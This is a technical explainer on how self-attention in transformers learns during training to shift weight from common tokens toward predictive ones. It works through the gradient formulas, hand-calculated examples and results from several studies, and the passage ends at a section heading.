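# How self-attention learns to weight predictive tokens over common ones

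## What does attention do in a model that predicts the next token?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network first proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The central component of a transformer is self-attention. At each point in the text, it gives every earlier word a weight and uses the weighted average of those words to help predict the next one. The weights usually start out close to equal and change during training, as an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions.

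In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) described self-attention in training as a "discriminative scanning algorithm", by which they mean that attention starts out even, then shifts towards words that occur with one particular next token and away from words that occur with many.

### Tokens and embeddings

Language models read tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly words, often with a space attached. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. For example, a 12-word German title in their textbook becomes 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, gives vocabulary sizes of about 128,000 tokens for the Llama 3 model family and 262,000 for the Gemma 3 family.

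Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers the network uses to represent it. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the list has 8,192 entries. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the network's other parameters.

In the transformers chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use an example that begins "The keys to the cabinet". The next word is "are" because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before it. The model makes its prediction from the position of the last token, "cabinet", which is the query token. The earlier tokens that it can attend to ("the", "keys", "to" and "the" again, ignoring capitals) are the contextual tokens, and "are" is the next token. During training, every position in a text serves as the query, so a passage of a thousand tokens provides about a thousand prediction problems. A mask hides everything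 to the right of the query, since otherwise the model could copy the answer.

### One attention layer

Write the sequence as $x_1, \dots, x_T$, with $x_T$ the query token and $x_{T+1}$ the next token. The calculation starts with a score for each pair of query token $m$ and contextual token $l$, the attention logit:

$$z_{ml} = \frac{(u_m W_Q)\cdot(u_l W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $u_m$ and $u_l$ are the two embeddings. The learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn them into a "query" vector and a "key" vector, each of length $d$, and the dot product measures how well they match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ helps training. The dot product of two long random vectors tends to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large values push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

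The softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. It takes the exponential of each number and divides by the total. Applied to the logits, it produces the attention weights:

$$b_t = \frac{\exp(z_{x_T x_t})}{\sum_{s=1}^{T-1} \exp(z_{x_T x_s})}$$

(Names vary. What Serret calls attention scores are the exponentials, before the division.) The output of the layer is the average of the contextual tokens under these weights, after a third learned matrix $W_V$ has turned each embedding into a "value" vector:

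$$a = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} b_t\, u_{x_t} W_V$$

Both sums stop at $T-1$ because the formulas here follow Tian and colleagues, who mask out the query token's attention to itself. In a standard transformer, the query token also attends to itself.

Finally, the decoder turns the vector $a$ into a score $s_n$ for each possible next token $n$, and a second softmax turns these scores into probabilities $p_n$. ("Decoder" can also mean an entire transformer that generates text, but here it means only this final step.) *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the textbook, gives an example with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

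In the cabinet example, if all four attention logits are zero, attention is uniform and each position gets a weight of 1/4. But "the" occupies two of the four positions, so it gets half of the attention in total, even though its logit is no higher than any other. If the logit of "keys" rises to 2 and the others stay at zero, "keys" gets 71% of the attention, and the combined share of the two occurrences of "the" drops to 19%.

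So the share of a token depends on two things: how many positions it fills and how high its logit is. For very long sequences, Tian and colleagues write the share of token $l$ as

$$c_l = \frac{P(l \mid m,n)\,\exp(z_{ml})}{\sum_{l'} P(l' \mid m,n)\,\exp(z_{ml'})}$$

where $P(l \mid m,n)$ is the fraction of positions that $l$ fills in sequences with query token $m$ and next token $n$. A word like "the" can hold a lot of attention while its logit is falling. Anyone who compares two measurements of attention has to check whether they refer to the logit, the weight at one position or the total share of a token.

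A real transformer has several such calculations side by side in each layer (each is an attention "head"), and stacks anywhere from a dozen to around a hundred layers with other components in between. It also has some way of encoding word order, which the formulas above lack: shuffle the contextual tokens and the output stays the same. With one layer and no word order, everything the model has learned fits into two tables. One, $Z$, holds the attention logit $z_{ml}$ for every pair of query and contextual token. The other, $Y$, holds a number $Y_{ln}$ for every pair of contextual token and next token: how much the decoder adds to the score of $n$ when attention rests entirely on $l$. The score is then just an average,

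$$s_n = \sum_l c_l\, Y_{ln}.$$

Tian and colleagues study these two tables directly, instead of the embeddings and matrices that generate them. This would be impractical in a real model, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens requires about a billion entries per table. But it makes the mathematics far easier, because each entry can change independently.

### Loss, error signal and gradient descent

Training needs a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For language models this is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

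$$L = -\log p_{x_{T+1}}$$

In the four-word example, the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next word is "all", and about 2.5 if it is "that". The loss would be zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1. Training lowers the average loss over all positions in the training text.

To lower it, one has to know in which direction to move each score. The answer is very simple. The loss falls fastest when each score $s_n$ moves in proportion to

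$$e_n = \mathbb{1}[n = x_{T+1}] - p_n,$$

where the first term is 1 for the observed next token and 0 for every other. This difference, observed minus predicted, is the error signal. If "all" comes next, the error signal is +0.56 for "all" and −0.33, −0.15 and −0.08 for the other three. The entries always sum to zero: whatever pushes the right token up pushes the rest down by the same total amount. On a single example the error never quite disappears, because a softmax with finite scores can't reach a probability of exactly 1. Over many examples it can average out to zero, and does so when the predicted probabilities match how often each continuation really occurs.

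Gradient descent is the procedure that carries this correction back to the parameters, the adjustable numbers of the model. The gradient $\nabla L$ collects the slopes of the loss with respect to every parameter. Each step moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way downhill,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far.

One training step is easy to work out by hand. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Logistic Regression* has a small classifier that should recognise a positive film review from two inputs, its counts of positive words (3) and negative words (2). All weights start at zero, so the classifier gives the review a probability of 0.5 of being positive. The right answer is 1, so the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 and the second by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10. The weight on *negative*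 words should not rise, but it does because this positive review contains some. Training on negative reviews is needed to push that weight back down.

The decoder table $Y$ follows the same rule of learning rate times error times input, and its input is the attention share of each token. Proofs about training usually go one step further and let the steps become infinitely small. The sequence of jumps then turns into a smooth curve that a differential equation describes, and this limit is called gradient flow. For the decoder table it reads

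$$\frac{dY_{ln}}{dt} = \eta_Y\, c_l\, e_n .$$

Tian and colleagues also rescale the attention output to unit length, which this version leaves out. If the whole model had one learning rate, $\eta$, it would only set how fast training proceeds in this limit. But Tian and colleagues give the decoder and the attention logits separate rates, $\eta_Y$ and $\eta_Z$. The ratio between them matters because it determines how much the decoder has learned by the time attention starts to change.

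The error signal corrects the attention logits only indirectly. A change in $z_{ml}$ affects the prediction only by altering the average that the decoder receives, so the error signal has to pass back through $Y$ before it reaches $Z$.

### Common, distinct and predictive tokens

Suppose that the training data contain just two sentences:

- The keys to the cabinet → **are**
- The key to the cabinet → **is**

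The query token is the same in both, as are "the" and "to". Only "keys" or "key" indicates which continuation follows.

A contextual token is distinct if it occurs with only one next token and common if it occurs with more than one. Let $\Omega(l)$ be the set of next tokens $n$ for which $P(l \mid n) > 0$, meaning that $l$ appears at least sometimes in sequences that continue with $n$. Then $l$ is distinct if $\Omega(l)$ has one member and common if it has more. Tian and colleagues give "the", "this" and "which" as typical common tokens. In the two sentences above, "the" and "to" are common, while "key" and "keys" are distinct.

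These labels depend on the training data, not on the words themselves. If the sentence "The keys to the cabinet fell" were added, "keys" would no longer be distinct. In a small dataset, a token can also look distinct only because its other continuations happen not to appear in it. In a large body of real text, hardly any ordinary word would be strictly distinct.

That makes a looser term necessary. A predictive token is a contextual token whose presence changes the probabilities of the next token, so that for at least one $n$

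$$P(n \mid m, l \text{ present}) \neq P(n \mid m).$$

A distinct token is the extreme case, where one continuation has all the probability. A common token can still be predictive. For example, a word that goes with "are" three times out of four is common by the definition, since it occurs with both continuations, but it still helps predict which one comes next.

### Frequency, co-occurrence and information

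"Common" does not simply mean "frequent" here, nor does "predictive" mean "rare". Three separate quantities are involved, which an example with invented counts can help distinguish. In the example, 100 of 1,000 training sequences have "cabinet" as the query token. Half of those 100 continue with "are" and half with "is".

| Contextual token | Sequences that contain it (of 1,000) | Sequences that contain it and have "cabinet" as query (of 100) | How often "are" follows in those |
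|---|---|---|---|
| the | 950 | 100 | 50% |
| filing | 42 | 40 | 50% |
| spare | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| keys | 45 | 30 | 100% |
| hinges | 6 | 5 | 100% |

The first column shows how frequent each token is, and the second shows how often it co-occurs with the query token. The third shows how well it predicts the next token, compared with a baseline of 50% without it.

"Filing" is a rare word that often co-occurs with "cabinet", but it doesn't help predict whether "is" or "are" comes next. "Keys" and "hinges" predict the verb equally well, but "keys" co-occurs with the query six times as often. Both are distinct tokens among the sequences with "cabinet" as the query, even if "keys" appears before other continuations elsewhere. Tian and colleagues count over all sequences in their analysis and suggest this local version of the definition as an extension. "Spare" is an in-between case because it is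 both common and predictive.

The literature's terms can mislead here. Tian and colleagues use *frequency bias* to mean a pull towards tokens that often co-occur with the query token, so it concerns the second column, not the first. They use *discriminative bias* to mean a pull towards distinct tokens and away from common ones. If a trained model attended to "keys" more than to "hinges", that would fit frequency bias but would not be evidence of discriminative bias, since both words settle the choice between "is" and "are". Testing for discriminative bias requires comparing tokens that co-occur with the query about equally often but differ in how much they help predict the next token.

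## What does the model learn before attention changes?

At the start of training, the decoder table $Y$ is zero or close to it, which is enough to keep attention from changing. Each score is an attention-weighted average of table entries, so when the entries are zero, the score is zero whatever the weights. Moving attention from one token to another then doesn't change the scores or the loss, so the gradient on every attention logit is zero.

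The decoder is free to move. Its update, $\eta_Y c_l e_n$, only requires that a token gets some attention and that the prediction is off. Take the two cabinet sentences again, with "are" and "is" as the only possible next tokens. Uniform attention gives "the" a share of 1/2, and "to" and "keys" (or "key") 1/4 each. Both verbs start with a probability of 0.5, so the error signal is +0.5 for the right one and −0.5 for the wrong one. Averaged over the two sentences, the first step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the table like this:

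| Contextual token | Entry for "are" | Entry for "is" |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 0 |
| keys | $+\eta/16$ | $-\eta/16$ |
| key | $-\eta/16$ | $+\eta/16$ |

"The" gets twice as much attention as "keys", but the second sentence cancels the first sentence's changes to the entries for "the". From the second step on, where attention goes affects the model's output, so the attention logits can start to change.

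The cancellation depends on balanced data. If three quarters of the sentences were about keys and continued with "are", the first step would raise the entry of "the" for "are" by $\eta/8$, and the entry of "keys" for "are" by only $3\eta/32$. So under uniform attention, the decoder learns both which tokens go together and which next tokens are frequent in general.

### Starting from small random weights

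Real models start from small random numbers, so the gradient on attention is not exactly zero. In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, Chen and Luo (2025) worked out how small it is for a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes. They gave all weights a typical size $\varepsilon$ and expanded the loss in powers of $\varepsilon$. The first term that depends on the weights is of order $\varepsilon^3$. It contains the value matrix and the two matrices of the feed-forward layer, which processes the attention output. The query and key matrices first appear at order $\varepsilon^5$, because their product multiplies the other three matrices.

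In the $\varepsilon^3$ term, every position has the same weight. The value weights grow towards a single direction, which is the summed embeddings of one class minus those of the other. This direction is again a co-occurrence statistic, now between tokens and class labels.

Chen and Luo also trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The value and feed-forward weights developed structure first, while the query and key weights changed little until the loss plateaued. In their theory, Chen and Luo assume that the other weights settle before attention starts to change, and they checked this assumption on synthetic data.

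A larger step can't always make up for a small attention gradient, because the gradient may not point in a useful direction. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved this for the very simple task of deciding whether a string of any length contains a certain symbol. Suppose attention starts out uniform and takes one gradient step of any size, and then the output weights train for any length of time. Whatever values the output weights had during the attention step, there is some target symbol that the model can't learn. Training only the attention weights or only the output weights also fails. The model can learn the task if the output weights take one step, then attention takes one, and then the output weights train until the loss settles. The output weights have to go first because, until they separate the target from the other symbols,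 the gradient on attention contains no information about which symbol is the target.

In an experiment with 50 symbols, training the output weights first and attention second produced a model that classified all test strings correctly. Accuracy was 76% when attention was trained first, 86% when only the output weights were trained, and 50%, which is chance, when only attention was trained. When everything was trained together, as is usual, attention began to change at around step 31 and had nearly finished by step 127. By then the output weights had long since begun to separate the target.

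### Word counts in translation models

The idea that the model learns attention second is older than these proofs. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. In an LSTM translation model, attention links each output word to positions in the source sentence. In the paper's first stage of training, attention is still uniform, and the model learns to translate individual words because certain source and output words appear in the same sentence pairs. In the second stage, when the correct output is "movie", attention goes to the German "Film" because the model already translates "Film" as "movie".

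To see what the first stage learns, they replaced the LSTM with a simpler model that averages the embeddings of all source words and feeds the average to a linear decoder. Let $\theta_{io}$ be the score that output word $o$ would get if attention rested entirely on source word $i$. With random starting weights and very long embeddings, gradient flow initially changes this score at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_{io}}{dt} = 2\Big(C_{io} - \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o'} C_{io'}\Big),$$

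where $|O|$ is the number of output words. $C_{io}$ is a count: each time $i$ and $o$ occur in the same sentence pair, it goes up by $1/L$, with $L$ the length of the source sentence. The factor $1/L$ is just the uniform attention weight. So the first gradient is a table of co-occurrence counts, with the average of each row subtracted.

Building the same table is the first step of IBM Model 1, a statistical method from 1993 for working out which source word accounts for each output word. The method divides each row of $C$ by its total to get translation probabilities, then uses them to align the words in each sentence pair. Both procedures start from equal weights and learn word translations from counts before they align words.

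The parallel is imperfect because dividing by the row total removes the source word's frequency, but subtracting the row average does not. A word as frequent as "the" therefore builds up large entries, which are positive for any output word more common than average, as in the lopsided version of the cabinet example.

Snell and colleagues tested the account by training models with attention frozen at uniform. For each position in the source text, they computed the probability that such a model would give the correct output if it attended only to that position. They then checked whether the position a normally trained model attended to most was among the top 5% by this measure.

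| Dataset | Agreement with frozen uniform attention | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 53% | 5% |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 65% | 5% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 20% | 8% |
| Multi30k (English to German captions) | 31% | 7% |
| IWSLT'14 (German to English talks) | 36% | 7% |

So a model whose attention never changed can often identify the word that a normally trained model ends up attending to. When Snell and colleagues took the word-by-word probabilities from the normally trained model, agreement was 60% on IMDB and 49% on Multi30k, which serves as a natural ceiling. Counts under uniform attention reach most of that agreement for film reviews, and less of it for translation. The figures slightly overstate agreement, because it rises and then falls during training and they reported the peak.

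The reverse experiment froze everything except attention at its random starting values, trained attention alone, and compared the result with normal attention. Agreement on IMDB was only 9%.

The most telling test is a task in which counts are useless. The model has to copy its input, and every input is a permutation of the same 40 words. Each input word then co-occurs with each output word equally often, so the table $C$ is flat and the model has nothing to learn in the first stage. Copying is an easy task, and one member of the team recalls expecting the model to succeed every time, but it failed on some of the 20 random starts. It always succeeded when the 40 words in each input were drawn from a list of 60, which makes the counts informative again.

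Attention can sometimes start learning without the counts if the starting weights happen to be favourable. Giving the model eight attention heads made success very likely, and a single head with favourable starting weights was enough.

Learning the word translations isn't always enough either. The LSTM never learned to rearrange words in a fixed scrambled order, even though the counts were as informative as in the 60-word copying task. LSTMs have a built-in bias toward attention that moves through the source from left to right.

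### How fast each set of weights grows

The table $Y$ merges the value matrices with the output matrix, which produces the final scores, but a transformer trains these weights separately. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) kept them separate in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* and calculated how fast each grows. Their transformer has several attention layers, a mask, learned weights for relative position, and residual connections, which pass each token's own embedding on alongside the attention output. It has no feed-forward layers, and each attention layer uses a single matrix in place of the product of the query and key matrices.

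With all weights at zero, the first gradient step moves only the output matrix. The gradient on the values contains the output matrix as a factor, so the values move at the second step. The gradient on attention contains both, so attention moves at the third. After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the leading terms are approximately

$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar B, \qquad V \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(s\eta)^2\,\bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top, \qquad W \approx \tfrac{1}{8}(s\eta)^4\,\bar Q$$

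for the output, value and attention matrices, the last two being the same in every layer. (The exact coefficients are binomial; these are their values when $s$ is large.) $\bar B$, $\bar\Phi$ and $\bar Q$ are fixed matrices that depend only on the training text.

The exponents follow from how the gradients depend on the weights. The output weights grow linearly, as $s\eta$. The gradient on the values is proportional to the output weights, and adding it up over $s$ steps gives $(s\eta)^2/2$. The gradient on attention is proportional to the product of the output weights and the values, $(s\eta)^3/2$, which adds up to $(s\eta)^4/8$. When $s\eta$ is 0.02, the multipliers for the output weights, values and attention are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002.

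Im and colleagues proved that the weights stay near these terms for a limited time, even when they start from very small random values. For a three-layer model and sequences of 200 tokens, the limit is $s\eta \leq 0.028$. The guarantee is weakest for attention. Its error bound is $13(s\eta)^5T$, where $T$ is the sequence length, and this is larger than the leading term for the random starts the theorem covers. So the theorem shows that the attention matrix stays tiny, but the evidence that it points along $\bar Q$ comes from the experiments.

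### What the three statistics measure

The *bigram* statistic records which token directly follows which:

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\Big(P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\Big),$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$, $P(j\mid i)$ the probability that $j$ comes right after it, and $|\mathcal V|$ the vocabulary size. The baseline is a uniform guess over the vocabulary and ignores how frequent $j$ is overall, so frequent tokens get high entries here as they did in the LSTM counts. In TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, the tokens most strongly linked to "red" include "ball", "car" and "truck".

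The *interchangeability* statistic is $\Sigma = \bar B^\top \bar B$. Leaving out the centring, its entries are

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \sum_k P(k)^2\,P(i\mid k)\,P(j\mid k),$$

which is large when $i$ and $j$ tend to follow the same tokens. "Happy" goes with "sad", "excited" and "scared", and "they" with "she", "he" and "it".

The *context* statistic looks further back:

$$\bar\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P(x_{t+1}=i,\; x_k=j) - \mu_j .$$

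It measures how often $j$ occurs anywhere before $i$, with $\mu_j$ subtracted so that each column averages to zero. The $1/t$ is the weight that uniform attention gives each of the $t$ positions. The earlier tokens that score high for "fish" include "pond", "lake" and "water".

The attention matrix combines these. The product $G = \Sigma\bar\Phi$ has an entry $G_{nl}$ for every next token $n$ and earlier token $l$, which is high if $l$ often comes before $n$ or before tokens that could stand in for $n$. Building $\bar Q$ from it takes four steps:

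1. At each position in the training text, give every token up to that position its score $G_{nl}$ for the token $n$ that actually comes next, minus the average score over all possible next tokens.
2. Subtract the average over those positions and divide by their number.
3. Add the result to the entry for the pair of query token and earlier token.
4. Average over the whole training text.

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the pair "cabinet" and "keys" receives the score of "keys" for "are" minus the sentence's average score. Each of these quantities is a count taken while all tokens have equal weight, so the first change in attention follows from statistics available before attention has learned anything.

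### Comparison with trained models

To check the formulas, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual matrices, which is 1 if both point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

At a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest cosine similarity over 100 passes through the data was 0.9995 for attention, 0.9992 for the values and 0.9985 for the output matrix. At the batch size used, 100 passes is about 3,200 steps, far more than the five or so the theorem covers. At a learning rate of 0.05, all similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the loss for a uniform guess over 3,000 words. Because cosine similarity ignores size, these results confirm what the weights encode but don't test the growth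 rates.

An ablation gives at least indirect evidence about size. In the model trained at the higher rate, Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time and measured the loss again.

| Component removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | 5.35 |
| attention matrix of one layer | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| value matrix of one layer | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| output matrix | 8.29 |

Removing the output matrix's predicted component makes the model do worse than a uniform guess, while removing attention's predicted component makes almost no difference. Nearly all of the improvement up to that point therefore came from the output and value weights.

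Im and colleagues also looked at Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. It has feed-forward layers and many heads per layer, so its weights don't correspond one-to-one to those in the theory. They compared patterns of correlation between tokens instead, using statistics from 100,000 samples of web text.

Early in training, the match was very strong for token representations in all layers and for attention in all layers but the first. It later faded, starting with the earlier layers, and heads in the middle of the network specialised first. This is good evidence that a real model passes through a stage in which its weights reflect simple corpus statistics, but weaker evidence about the order of learning, because a match in direction doesn't show which weights the model's predictions depended on.

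### When the order is visible

The lag also appears in models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, Li, Li and Risteski (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on documents generated from ten topics of ten words each. For about 400 steps the value matrix grew while the query and key matrices stayed near zero. Then the query and key matrices grew while the value matrix changed little. They proved that under uniform attention the best value matrix links words of the same topic. Given those values, the best attention weights favour words of the same topic on average. A four-layer model trained on Wikipedia showed roughly the same two stages, the first lasting about 100 steps. They explain that the key matrix grows slowly at first because its gradient contains the query matrix, which is close to zero, while the gradient on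 the values contains the attention weights, which sum to one. But they chose the initialisation and learning rate to make the two stages visible, and they note that training with common default settings usually doesn't show them.

*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) shows for a simplified dataset that the growth of the query and key weights depends on the ratio of their learning rate to that of the output and value weights.

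Han and Ghoshdastidar found the lag in all six of the small tasks they tested under joint training. In one of them, a language over the letters a and b, the output weights led only very briefly and attention finished first. In another, where a string must contain two target symbols, training attention alone gave 94% accuracy, about the same as training the output weights first (93%). That model had four heads, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suspect that some of them favoured a target symbol by chance from the beginning. This fits the copying experiment, where one head out of eight with a favourable random start was enough. The order probably holds most strictly in small models with few heads, which are also the models the proofs cover.

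In all these accounts, the gradient on attention passes through the values and the decoder, so it is weak or uninformative until they have learned something. They first learn counts under uniform attention, but the accounts differ in what is counted. In the LSTM models, the counts pair any source word with any output word of the same sentence pair, and in the topic model, they pair any two words of a document. With residual connections, as in the model of Im and colleagues, the output matrix first learns from the query token and the token right after it, and the wider context comes in only with the values. In the one-layer model of Tian and colleagues, which has no residual connection and masks the query token, the decoder learns from the contextual tokens from the first step.

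## Why does the gradient then favour predictive tokens?

Once the decoder table has non-zero entries, the prediction depends on where attention goes. Suppose the share $c_l$ of token $l$ rises slightly. Each score $s_n$ then changes by $Y_{ln}$ times that increase, and the loss falls by $e_n$ for every unit that $s_n$ rises. Per unit of extra attention, the loss therefore falls by

$$g_l = \sum_n e_n\,Y_{ln}.$$

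This is token $l$'s contribution to the correct prediction. It is positive if the decoder already links $l$ to the token that actually follows, and negative if it links $l$ to a different one.

Attention shares have to sum to one, though, so a token can only gain at the expense of others. If the logit of $l$ rises, the softmax changes the share of each token $k$ at the rate $c_l(\mathbb{1}[k=l] - c_k)$. Multiplying each change by that token's contribution and adding them up gives

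$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ml}} = \sum_k g_k\, c_l\,(\mathbb{1}[k=l]-c_k) = c_l\,(g_l - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_k c_k\, g_k .$$

Gradient descent moves the logit by this amount times the learning rate. So the logit rises if the token contributes more than the attention-weighted average and falls if it contributes less, even if its contribution is positive. Because of the factor $c_l$, the logit of a token with little attention changes slowly, however useful the token is.

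None of this depends on the model having one layer. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same formula in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* for a standard attention head with separate query, key and value matrices. Their version has the opposite sign because they measure how much each position adds to the loss. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) uses the formula to study how fine-tuning on written-out reasoning affects a model's recall of distant text. The preference for predictive tokens comes from what the decoder has learned by the time attention starts to change, not from the formula.

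### A worked example

The query is again "cabinet", and "are" and "is" are equally likely to follow. In sequences that continue with "are", "the" fills half of the positions, "keys" 30% and "hinges" 20%. In sequences that continue with "is", "the" again fills half, "key" 30% and "hinge" 20%. "The" is therefore a common token, and the other four are distinct.

As in the two-sentence example, all weights start at zero and the error signal is +0.5 for the right verb and −0.5 for the wrong one. Each token's share of attention equals the fraction of positions it fills. Now take one decoder step at a learning rate of 1, averaged over both kinds of sequence:

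- "The" gets updates of ½(0.5 × 0.5) and −½(0.5 × 0.5) for "are", which cancel as before, so its whole row stays at zero.
- "Keys" occurs only before "are", so nothing cancels its update of ½(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.075. Its entry for "is" becomes −0.075.
- "Hinges" gets 0.05 for "are" and −0.05 for "is" in the same way.

In an "are" sequence, "keys" then contributes 0.5 × 0.075 + (−0.5) × (−0.075) = 0.075. "Hinges" contributes 0.05 and "the" contributes nothing. The attention-weighted average is 0.3 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0325. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the attention updates:

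| Contextual token | Share | Contribution | Update in "are" sequences | Average over both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0 | −0.01625 | −0.01625 |
| keys | 0.3 | 0.075 | +0.01275 | +0.006375 |
| hinges | 0.2 | 0.05 | +0.0035 | +0.00175 |

By symmetry, "key" and "hinge" get the same updates as "keys" and "hinges". The last column halves the figures for the distinct tokens because each occurs in only half of the sequences, while "the" gets a negative update in all of them. With a learning rate of 1 for attention as well, the share of "the" drops from 50% to 49.5%.

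The calculation keeps the error signal at ±0.5, although the decoder step has already improved the prediction a little. Recomputing the error would make every update about 3% smaller but wouldn't change their relative sizes.

"The" contributes nothing to the prediction in either kind of sequence, but it takes up half of the attention. It loses some of it because the model would predict better if more attention went to "keys".

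The effect also reinforces itself, because a token with more attention gets larger decoder updates, which raise its contribution and so attract more attention. Agarwal and colleagues compare this loop to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data to sources and re-estimating the sources. They present this only as an analogy, since they don't derive an objective guaranteed to improve at each step.

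### When a perfect clue loses

With the shares changed to 0.5 for "the", 0.45 for "keys" and 0.05 for "hinges", and matching changes for "key" and "hinge", "hinges" still determines the verb whenever it occurs. But its contribution is now only 0.0125, while the average has risen to 0.05125. The average updates become −0.0256 for "the", +0.0138 for "keys" and −0.0010 for "hinges", so the logit for "hinges" now falls even though it is a distinct token.

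The logit of "hinges" falls, but its share of attention still rises slightly in this first step, from 5% to 5.03%, because the logit of "the" falls much further. But the share of "hinges" shrinks relative to that of "keys".

If common tokens fill half of the positions and two distinct tokens divide the rest, the rarer distinct token must fill more than about 14.6% of positions for its logit to rise at first. This threshold exists because a rare token gets small decoder updates, which make its contribution small, and the softmax then compares that contribution with an average dominated by the more frequent distinct token.

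This effect disappears in *Scan and Snap*, where Tian and colleagues rescale the attention output to unit length. Write $f_l$ for the token's share after rescaling. The update becomes

$$f_l\,\Big(g_l - f_l \sum_k f_k\, g_k\Big),$$

so the amount that a token's contribution has to exceed is now proportional to its own share. A rare clue contributes little, but it also has little to beat. Under the conditions of their theorem, the logit of every distinct token rises at a rate proportional to $f_l^2$, and the logit of a single common token falls.

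Repeating the second example with this rescaling gives "hinges" an update of about +0.0004 and "keys" about +0.031. The update for "keys" is 81 times larger because "keys" is nine times as frequent and the update is proportional to the square of a token's frequency. So normalisation changes the direction in which a rare clue's logit moves, but the frequent clue's logit still grows much faster. Neither version exactly matches an ordinary transformer, which usually normalises the sum of the attention output and the residual connection.

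### Discriminativeness times frequency

Real words are rarely either perfect clues or completely uninformative, so a more general rule is needed. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *JoMA*, a later analysis that adds a feed-forward layer, give one. Early growth depends on the quantity

$$\Delta_{lm} = \mathbb{E}[\,g \mid l, m\,]\; P(l \mid m).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient that reaches one unit of the feed-forward layer, not the contribution $g_l$ above. In the one-layer model, that unit corresponds to a next token $n$, and $g$ corresponds to the error signal $e_n$. The first factor is the average error for $n$ when token $l$ is present with query $m$, which measures how discriminative $l$ is. The second factor is how often $l$ occurs with $m$.

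$\Delta$ sets how fast the weight between token and unit initially grows, and these weights determine the attention logit. In the first example, "keys" fills 15% of positions and has an average error of 0.5 for "are", so $\Delta = 0.075$, which equals its decoder entry after one step.

The hand calculation can be written in the same terms. Let $\Delta_{ln}$ be the product for next token $n$, with the query fixed. If the average contribution $\bar g$ is the same in every sequence, as it is in these examples, the first attention update without normalisation is

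$$\sum_n \Delta_{ln}^2 \;-\; P(l\mid m)\,\bar g .$$

The first term is the benefit of attending to the token itself, and the second is the benefit given up by taking attention away from other tokens. Because $\Delta$ is squared, evidence against a next token counts as much as evidence for it.

The gradient can therefore favour a frequent token that predicts well over a rare one that predicts perfectly. Suppose "spare" fills 30% of positions before "are" and 10% before "is", while "front" fills 10% before "are" and 30% before "is". The token "hinges" fills 5% before "are" and never appears before "is", "hinge" fills 5% before "is" and never appears before "are", and "the" fills the remaining 55% in both cases.

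| Contextual token | Frequency $P(l \mid m)$ | Discriminativeness for "are" | $\Delta$ for "are" | First attention update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | −0.0058 |
| spare | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.0029 |
| hinges | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | +0.00005 |

"Spare" points to the wrong verb a quarter of the time, and "hinges" never does. But "spare" is eight times as frequent, so its $\Delta$ is four times as large, and its logit rises about 60 times as fast. Attention to "hinges" can improve only the few predictions in which that word has a noticeable share.

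Tian and colleagues describe distinct tokens as having a large $|\Delta|$ and common tokens as having a $\Delta$ near zero. This is slightly imprecise, because a rare distinct token also has a small $\Delta$. They also assume that the statistics of $g$ stay fixed, which is more plausible early in training than later, when the errors shrink.

The separate logits in the examples are another simplification. Tian and colleagues point out that real models compute logits from embeddings, which lets attention generalise between similar tokens. If "hinges" and "keys" had similar embeddings, what the model learns about the frequent word could also apply to the rare one. Tian and colleagues leave this analysis to future work.

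### The same product in other models

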